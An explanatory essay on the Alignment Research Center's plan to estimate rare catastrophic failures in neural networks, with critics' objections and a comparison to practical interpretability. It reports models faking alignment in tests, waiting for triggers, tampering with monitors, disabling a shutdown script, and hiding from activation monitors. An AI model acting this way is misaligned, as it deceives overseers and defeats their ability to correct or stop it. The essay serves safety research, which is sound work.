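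This answer requires access to training from the beginning. David Matolcsi, who worked at the Center from October 2023 to January 2025, points out in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* (2025) that a company might stop training models from scratch and only train an earlier model further. He thinks the Center would accept that this could be fatal to its plans, unless the company agreed to train a new model. An outside evaluator who receives only the finished weights would have the same problem.

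### Inputs without a formula

The results for random networks assume the inputs are Gaussian. There is no known formula for the questions people ask a chatbot, only a large collection of examples. Several people note in the discussion of Matolcsi's post that treating a generator of realistic questions as the first part of the network only moves the problem to the generator, because its own training data come from the real world.

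The Center's answer is to learn about the inputs from examples and to analyse only the network mechanistically. Winer points out that nobody can deduce how often people ask for help with homework, so it has to be measured. He considers learning about the inputs from examples safe because training has optimised the network to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised the world in this way. Deliberately planted training data would be an exception.

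In his simplest example, the input x is a single number from a Gaussian with known variance but unknown mean μ, and there are T examples of x. Sampling runs the network f on all T examples and averages the results. The alternative is to estimate μ from the examples and then calculate the average of f under the resulting Gaussian. The mean squared error is proportional to 1/T for both methods, but the second has a smaller constant.

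The difference can be large for rare failures. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and the network fails whenever x exceeds a threshold. With T = 10,000, the estimate of μ is typically off by 0.01, which leads to these errors:

| Failure threshold | True failure rate | Relative error of sampling | Relative error with the estimated mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00135 | 27% | 3% |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | about 1,900% | 5% |

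However, the second method is accurate only if the inputs are Gaussian. Suppose one input in 100,000 comes from a different source, with a mean of 6 instead of 0. The true failure rate at a threshold of 5 is then about 30 times the estimate, and there is a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 examples comes from that source. The estimate still depends on unseen inputs following the same distribution as the examples, although it no longer depends on the network behaving the same way on both.

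Winer suggests richer families of distributions, such as those produced by image-generating networks with random parameters. He says the Center has spent very little time on this, but that what was a problem with no known approach is now a list of well-defined technical questions.

The family may also have to include inputs that nobody can generate. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a model that behaves catastrophically when it receives the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. We can describe this input exactly, as two primes with a particular product, but nobody can currently write it down. Training the behaviour out of the model therefore requires a distribution that an algorithm can analyse without sampling from it.

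### What "as cheap as training" means

If producing the advice takes as long as training, the developer faces what the Center calls an alignment tax of 100%. But the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle allows producing the advice to take any constant multiple of the training time, even 1,000 times as long, which no developer would accept. Matolcsi describes an earlier hope that the tax would be an acceptably small percentage of the training compute.

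The computation required is also a reason to limit the advice's length. For a network with a trillion parameters, the limit means an explanation of roughly a trillion parameters. An algorithm has to update the advice throughout training, so each update should be about as fast as an update to the network.

For large models, the most important factor is how fast the compute needed for explanation grows with training compute. Suppose the two are equal for a network trained with 10¹⁰ operations, but explanation compute then grows as the 1.1 power of training compute. Explaining a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would take about 40 times as much compute as training it. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano therefore describes his bet that explanations can be found with a feasible amount of compute as a hypothesis about scaling laws. His evidence is that mathematicians have found thousands of surprising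 phenomena by hand and have reliably been able to explain them the same way. He hopes that gradient descent can likewise be used to explain what it has found.

Much of the cost of training current language models comes from pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word of a text. Matolcsi points out that the explanation would also have to start during pre-training, before anyone knows which behaviour will matter. It would have to cover the model's general abilities well enough that a little extra work could later turn it into an explanation of any particular behaviour. He finds this "very daunting". The matching sampling principle does not remove the difficulty and arguably increases it, because the advice has to work for random questions about the network.

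### Matolcsi's criticisms, before and after the matching sampling principle

Matolcsi published his criticisms in May 2025, six months before ARC introduced the matching sampling principle. He put the chance that the full plan would succeed at about 0%, while his former colleagues usually said 10–20%. ARC recommends his posts for understanding the objections to its research. In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC replied to the posts point by point.

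Matolcsi worried most about what he calls empirical regularities. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, follows the word "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and the weights don't explain why the data were like that. Anyone explaining the model has to take such facts as given. But if they can also take it as given that "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", the explanation offers no protection against a model that behaves well only in tests. Matolcsi saw no clear way to separate the two kinds of fact.

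The 2026 reply narrows the problem. The Center used to think that even some logical facts, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns, might have to count as regularities. It now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, an estimator should predict how much losing its queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning, and do so more accurately than playing out a set of games would. Only facts about real-world data would remain unexplained. Among these, the estimator would favour simple facts, which counts against "this model always behaves well" because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself.

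The reply clearly answers the criticism for networks that play chess or sort numbers, so the Center can't excuse a failure there by calling it an empirical regularity. The criticism still applies to language models. In an earlier reply, another defender of the Center's work conceded that no realistic safety application could avoid the issue, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data. The Center has postponed the problem until it can explain purely computational networks.

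A second worry was how to divide a limited budget among everything one could explain. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An algorithm rewarded for deeper explanations might use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that plans to deceive. Under the matching sampling principle, the advice describes only the structure that training put into the network, and the estimator uses its own computing time for unimportant details. The 2026 reply concludes that explaining the network no longer requires a choice of what to explain. It accepts that a similar choice remains for the input data, where the estimator should learn roughly the same facts as the model. Nobody can test the conclusion about the network without a working method for finding advice.

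Other criticisms still largely apply. A model may use a search engine or talk to people, so its success depends on things outside its weights. The reply proposes learning predictions about the outside world the way models do, but says the Center has worked less on this. Matolcsi also asked how to explain the behaviour of other agents. If a model builds another AI system to do its work, an explanation that relies on the new system's competence and goals can't show whether that system will use legitimate means. The reply agrees that the Center's approach offers no guarantee about such systems.

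Matolcsi also questions the assumption that every surprising fact has a short explanation. The Hadamard conjecture states that whenever n is a multiple of four, there is an n × n table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but he and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for it. The Center is therefore more or less committed to believing that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation everyone has missed. The matching sampling principle relies on the same assumption, so this objection is as strong as it was in 2025.

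Matolcsi wrote that he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" by a single method that could explain several small networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and that such a method would give him hope for more realistic cases. The Center does not yet have one for the networks in AlgZoo.

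## What would reliable estimates of rare behaviour add for safety?

Developers could train a network to lower its estimated rate of catastrophic behaviour, even if nobody had ever seen it fail. This is the main use the Alignment Research Center intends for mechanistic estimates. It requires an estimator that works on trained networks, which nobody has yet, and a detector for the catastrophic harm. Many interpretability researchers would rather work on tools that already help with current models.

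### Training the network to lower the estimate

The Alignment Research Center starts from a simple form of adversarial training. It involves a network M, a catastrophe detector C and an input distribution D, and alternates between two steps:

1. Adjust D to raise E[C(M(x))], so that D produces inputs on which the network is more likely to fail.
2. Adjust the weights of M to lower E[C(M(x))].

With sampling, both steps need an example of the failure. If the detector labels every sampled output 0, the estimated rate is zero and stays zero after a small change to D or the weights, so it gives no direction for either step.

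A mechanistic estimate of the failure rate could be above zero even when no sampled input causes a failure, so developers could use it in training. In the simplest version the Alignment Research Center describes, the developer takes a Gaussian distribution D over the network's inputs, adjusts its mean and covariance to raise the estimated rate, then trains the network to lower it. The training covers a whole region of inputs that contains catastrophic ones, so nobody has to find any of them.

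A simpler approach is to run the detector on every output after release and block whatever it flags. This would provide much of the same protection without new theory if the detector needs little computation and a safe alternative action exists. The Center assumes that this would take too much computation, because a careful detector may need much more than the network itself. Blocking an output could also be catastrophic in an emergency if there is no safe alternative.

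### A rare event with a very high loss

Consider again the network that misbehaves only when three independent neurons are all active. Each is active on one input in 1,000, so the network fails on one input in a billion. Suppose each failure has a loss of one billion, so failures add 1 to the average loss, and ordinary inputs have an average loss of 2.00. A change to the weights would make one of the neurons active on only one input in a million, but would raise the ordinary loss by 0.01.

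| | Original weights | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from ordinary inputs | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Failure rate | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² |
| Loss from failures | 1 | 0.001 |
| True average loss | 3.00 | 2.011 |
| Average over ten million runs with no failure | 2.00 | 2.01 |

The change is worth making, but ten million random runs have only a 1% chance of including a failure. If they include none, the original weights look better, so ordinary training would keep them. If they include one, it adds 100 to the sampled average, a hundred times what failures add to the true average.

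An estimator that knew about the three neurons could write the loss from failures as

L × a × b × c,

where L is one billion and a, b and c are the fractions of inputs on which the neurons are active. The derivative with respect to a is L × b × c = 1,000, so training has a strong reason to reduce a. The ten million runs would activate each neuron about 10,000 times, which is enough to measure a, b and c accurately even if all three are never active together. (A fully mechanistic estimator would deduce these fractions as well.)

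The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. If it were ten times too low, failures would seem to add 0.1 to the loss, which is still more than the 0.01 the change would add. The change would stop seeming worthwhile only if the estimate were about 100 times too low.

But the matching sampling principle would not guarantee even this much, because an estimate of zero already satisfies it for failures this rare.

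The Alignment Research Center expects such mechanistic training to produce models that generalise very differently. These models would use some of their capacity to avoid rare events, which might worsen their ordinary performance, as in the table. This would be especially useful if the rare event became more common after release.

Training could also exploit mistakes in the estimator. Suppose training made each of the three neurons active on one input in 10,000, but all three on the same inputs. An estimator that still assumed independence would report a rate of 10⁻¹², a thousand times lower than before, even though the true rate had risen 100,000-fold to 10⁻⁴. To avoid this, the estimator would have to detect new correlations as training created them. The Center has not yet tested mechanistic training on a rare failure.

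### Would this expose a deceptive model?

The Center claims that good mechanistic estimates for the most capable models should reveal deceptive alignment during training, even if the model behaves well on every training input.

The argument is that a deceptive model must distinguish tests from real opportunities, and will probably sometimes mistake a test for an opportunity and act catastrophically in it. A benign model would do this only by accident, which is extremely unlikely because catastrophic actions tend to be complicated.

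Suppose the deceptive model makes this mistake once in 10¹² tests, and a benign model would take such an action by accident once in 10³⁰. Sampling would find no failures in either. But an estimator that was wrong by a factor of a million in either direction could still distinguish them, because its estimate would be at least 10⁻¹⁸ for the deceptive model and at most 10⁻²⁴ for the benign one.

A model could also avoid detection without recognising tests. If it acts catastrophically at random with a probability of 10⁻¹¹ per task, it has a 1% chance of doing so during a billion training tasks. Over a trillion tasks in deployment, it would do so about ten times. An accurate estimate of the rate would reveal this risk, but more realistic tests would not help, because the inputs may be the same in training and deployment.

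The estimator would give probabilities of outcomes, not report that a model is deceptive. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, a reply on the Center's behalf gives the example of a chess program that sometimes decides not to play well. The estimator would give a lower probability of winning in those games, but it would never output that the program isn't trying. For a more dangerous model, one would ask how likely it is that an investigation of an incident would find something horribly wrong. The Center expects this probability to rise sharply when the model begins an attempt to take over.

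The argument fails if the deceptive model never makes a mistake on the test distribution. For example, it might wait to misbehave until it sees the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the testers cannot solve. The argument also fails if the detector raises too many false alarms. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless action in a billion, the estimated rate is about 10⁻⁹ for both models, and the deceptive model's extra 10⁻¹² is almost impossible to detect.

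### What an estimate cannot supply

A model that fools the detector can have an estimated rate of zero and still be dangerous. The Center proposes using a weaker, trusted AI system as the detector. Its advantages are that it could spend longer on each action than the stronger model did, question that model about its reasons, run experiments, and flag anything it doesn't understand.

The detector can miss most catastrophes and still be useful. In the Center's example, an AI guards a diamond and could tamper with the cameras to hide a theft. Even a skilled thief might get caught once in a trillion attempts, and training could reduce the estimated rate of detectable tampering. But if the AI knows of a kind of tampering that the detector can never recognise, no estimate based on the detector will reveal it.

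To deal with such cases, the Center hopes to develop mechanistic anomaly detection. One would first explain why the detector normally outputs 0 in training. A second function A would then output 1 whenever the detector outputs 0 for an unusual reason, for instance because someone has altered the camera image. Developers would train the network to minimise

E[max{C(M(x)), A(x)}],

which counts both recognised catastrophes and outputs that look harmless for the wrong reason. This is still only an idea. Winer admits in the Alignment Research Center's overview of its research that nobody has turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture. He can't explain how it would work, and doubts that his colleagues could.

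Someone also has to decide what counts as harm. The Center reserves "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur, such as destroying all life on Earth. By this definition, a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but not catastrophic. For ordinary good behaviour, Winer favours an AI that helps people according to their current preferences and leaves hard questions for them to decide later. The technical problem is how to reward the AI for improving the world rather than for persuading the user that it has improved. He calls this the most neglected part of the Center's plan and expects it will take years before anyone can test a solution.

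A commenter on *Returning to ARC* argues that this problem comes before all the others. Whether an action serves someone's intentions depends on the person, the context and the consequences, and a complete account of the network's computation would not determine which differences in these matter. The commenter accepts that mechanistic methods could give strong assurance about narrower properties, such as whether a system accessed forbidden data or took an irreversible action without confirmation.

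The Center has deliberately left these questions for later because it thinks it is more likely to fail at estimating the probability of a specified catastrophe than at finding a specification worth using. This order seems reasonable, since many narrow catastrophes are easy to specify and nobody can yet estimate their rates in a large model. But while these questions remain open, a working estimator would not by itself make AI systems safe.

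The estimate also covers only the inputs that D includes, and someone has to choose D.

### A rate estimate in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a developer wants to argue that a model will probably cause no catastrophe in n queries, an estimated rate supplies one of the four numbers needed. Let q be the rate at which the detector fires on the test distribution, and let r be the lowest probability with which it catches any catastrophe. Suppose also that no input is more than k times as likely in deployment as in testing. Then

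expected number of catastrophes ≤ n × k × q / r.

With n = 10 billion, k = 100 and r = 0.5, a million test runs without a failure would show that q is below about 3 × 10⁻⁶ (at 95% confidence). For that value of q, the formula gives an upper bound of six million catastrophes. Reducing this bound to 0.1 would require q to be at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, and random testing would need about 60 trillion runs without a failure to establish that. If the detector caught only one catastrophe in a million (r = 10⁻⁶), q could be at most 10⁻¹⁹.

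A mechanistic estimate could be that small, but a heuristic argument doesn't prove that q is below any given value. The developer would need evidence that the estimator is reliable, such as accurate estimates for failures common enough to measure by testing, or for failures that researchers had planted at known rates. Applying this evidence to much rarer failures again assumes that the unseen cases resemble the seen ones. k and r would have to come from other work, and r is especially hard to establish for kinds of catastrophe that nobody has thought of.

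A high estimate would need much less supporting evidence than a low one to be useful. It could give a developer a reason to delay a release and look for the failure, and the structure behind the estimate might suggest where to look.

Another form of interpretability could help show what a model is planning, though it would not directly give a failure rate. In the discussion of *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), a commenter suggests safety cases based on "concept bottlenecks", which describe a model's activations through a limited set of concepts. The commenter compares these to safety cases that rely on reading a model's written reasoning, and thinks the ones based on concept bottlenecks may still work when a model detects that it is being watched.

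### Christiano's case for the attempt

In August 2026, Christiano returned to lead the Center and gave his reasons in *Returning to ARC*. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods for keeping AI under control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He uses "break down" to mean that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over.

He argues that the existing methods could all fail at about the same time. Some researchers adjust the training process, hoping that models will generalise well. But very capable models might always learn to pursue whatever is rewarded in training, however developers adjust the process. Others monitor models and block harmful actions, but this stops working when people can't recognise a malicious action even after an untrusted AI adviser has pointed it out. Better detection of misalignment helps only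 if developers then have an effective response.

Unlike all of these, a mechanistic loss could depend on what the model would do outside the training distribution. An estimator could distinguish two models by how they work, even if they behave identically in training and so get the same score on any test of their behaviour there.

Christiano puts the chance of finding explanations with feasible resources below 50%, and the chance of achieving the Center's most ambitious goals at about 10%. He sees a significant chance of recognising failure within 6 to 12 months. He expects the Center's work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. A project with a 10% chance of removing the risk entirely would reduce it from 20% to 18%. The smaller reduction he expects therefore allows for success that comes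 too late, is incomplete, or would have happened anyway. These are personal judgements, unsupported by any calculation, from the head of the organisation, who supports the project although he thinks it will probably fail.

### Objections in the replies

Some readers questioned the 20–30% figure. One argued that most alignment work at AI companies consists of adding training tasks loosely associated with good behaviour, and that no current technique has a real chance of working on much more capable systems. If so, the figure is far too low and the need for a new method is greater, but the Center's method is no more likely to work.

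Christiano himself raised a stronger argument against joining the Center. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could prevent a takeover in principle, but that developers will apply them too poorly to do so. In that case, improving how developers use these methods might reduce the risk more than inventing new ones.

Another reader asked why a model that games behavioural tests would not learn to game the explanations too. The Center replied that a model can control its behaviour in training but should not be able to hide how it works from a good mechanistic estimator. The Center would test any proposed algorithm against a model that was trying to get a low loss for its own purposes. This reply answers the objection only if the estimator is as good as the Center hopes. The example of three neurons with hidden correlations shows how training could exploit a weaker estimator.

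Several other objections received no direct answer:

- The detector has to judge whether an action will have catastrophic consequences in the long run.
- Future models may keep learning after release, so an estimate for fixed weights would go out of date.
- Harm may come from many AI agents interacting over a long time, as in the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.
- Short explanations of how a model achieves its abilities might help people build more capable models more cheaply.

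One commenter dismissed the plan as a bet on P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The Center replied that the plan might well fail, but that it has little to do with P = NP because its estimators don't have to solve hard problems exactly. If a model misbehaves only when its input solves a randomly chosen logical puzzle, the average rate over all such puzzles may be a good enough estimate, even though nobody can tell whether this particular puzzle has a solution.

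### The case for practical interpretability

Many researchers doubt that anyone will fully understand large networks in time to help. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now works on problems in current models that resemble those it expects in more capable AI, and measures progress by performance on specific tasks.

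The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by researchers at Anthropic. In existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model recognised the tests and behaved well in them. The auditors used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction might have caused some of the bad behaviour, but Nanda and his colleagues don't think it did.

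The auditors understood the model only very incompletely. Their simple method also worked better than sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations into more interpretable features. Researchers had studied sparse autoencoders for years, and Google DeepMind had spent much of 2024 on them. It concluded that it had learned little from steadily reducing their approximation error, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for the autoencoders to be useful.

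Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside the model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, Nanda's team read its written reasoning and found confusion about whether to finish the task before allowing shutdown. After they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

These examples are good evidence that partial methods can find and explain failures in large models today. However, a failure rate of 8% is easy to measure once the test works, so the examples provide little evidence about failures that occur once in a billion queries.

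Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal of full understanding a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares pursuing this goal to using a debugger instead of guessing from a program's printed output, and argues that methods people understand are more likely to keep working on future models. As evidence of progress, he cites circuits with about half a dozen components for behaviours that previously required over two dozen attention heads. But his team found these circuits in models it had trained to be easier to interpret.

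According to one reply to Gao, no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and a partial answer might miss the structure that matters. The Center avoids the first problem because its explanations are for an algorithm, not for people. A more sympathetic reply points out that practical methods have a weakness too. If developers select or train models using a signal from the activations, they also reward models that hide what the signal measures.

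*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between the two sides and proposes training specialised AI assistants to interpret other models.

The Center responds to the practical approach partly by saying that its own work has a different purpose. Christiano considers detection and other current methods valuable, but wants an alternative in case they fail. Subtracting a direction from Sonnet 4.5's activations revealed bad behaviour without removing its cause. The Center also aims to capture everything a model has learned, whereas Nanda's team expects many untidy rules of thumb to remain after it explains the main structure, and is willing to ignore or bound them. Ignoring them may be harmless for common behaviour, but a one-in-a-billion failure could easily depend on one of them.

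The two sides agree that researchers need an objective way to measure progress. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) describes matching the accuracy of sampling as a "practical intermediate target" for complete understanding. Nanda's team would want evidence from more realistic models, because it thinks very small ones differ too much from the most capable systems to be a good default place to work. It also wants to judge ambitious methods by what they achieve on useful tasks. The Center's estimators have not yet met that standard, because nobody has used one to find or fix a failure in a model that people use.
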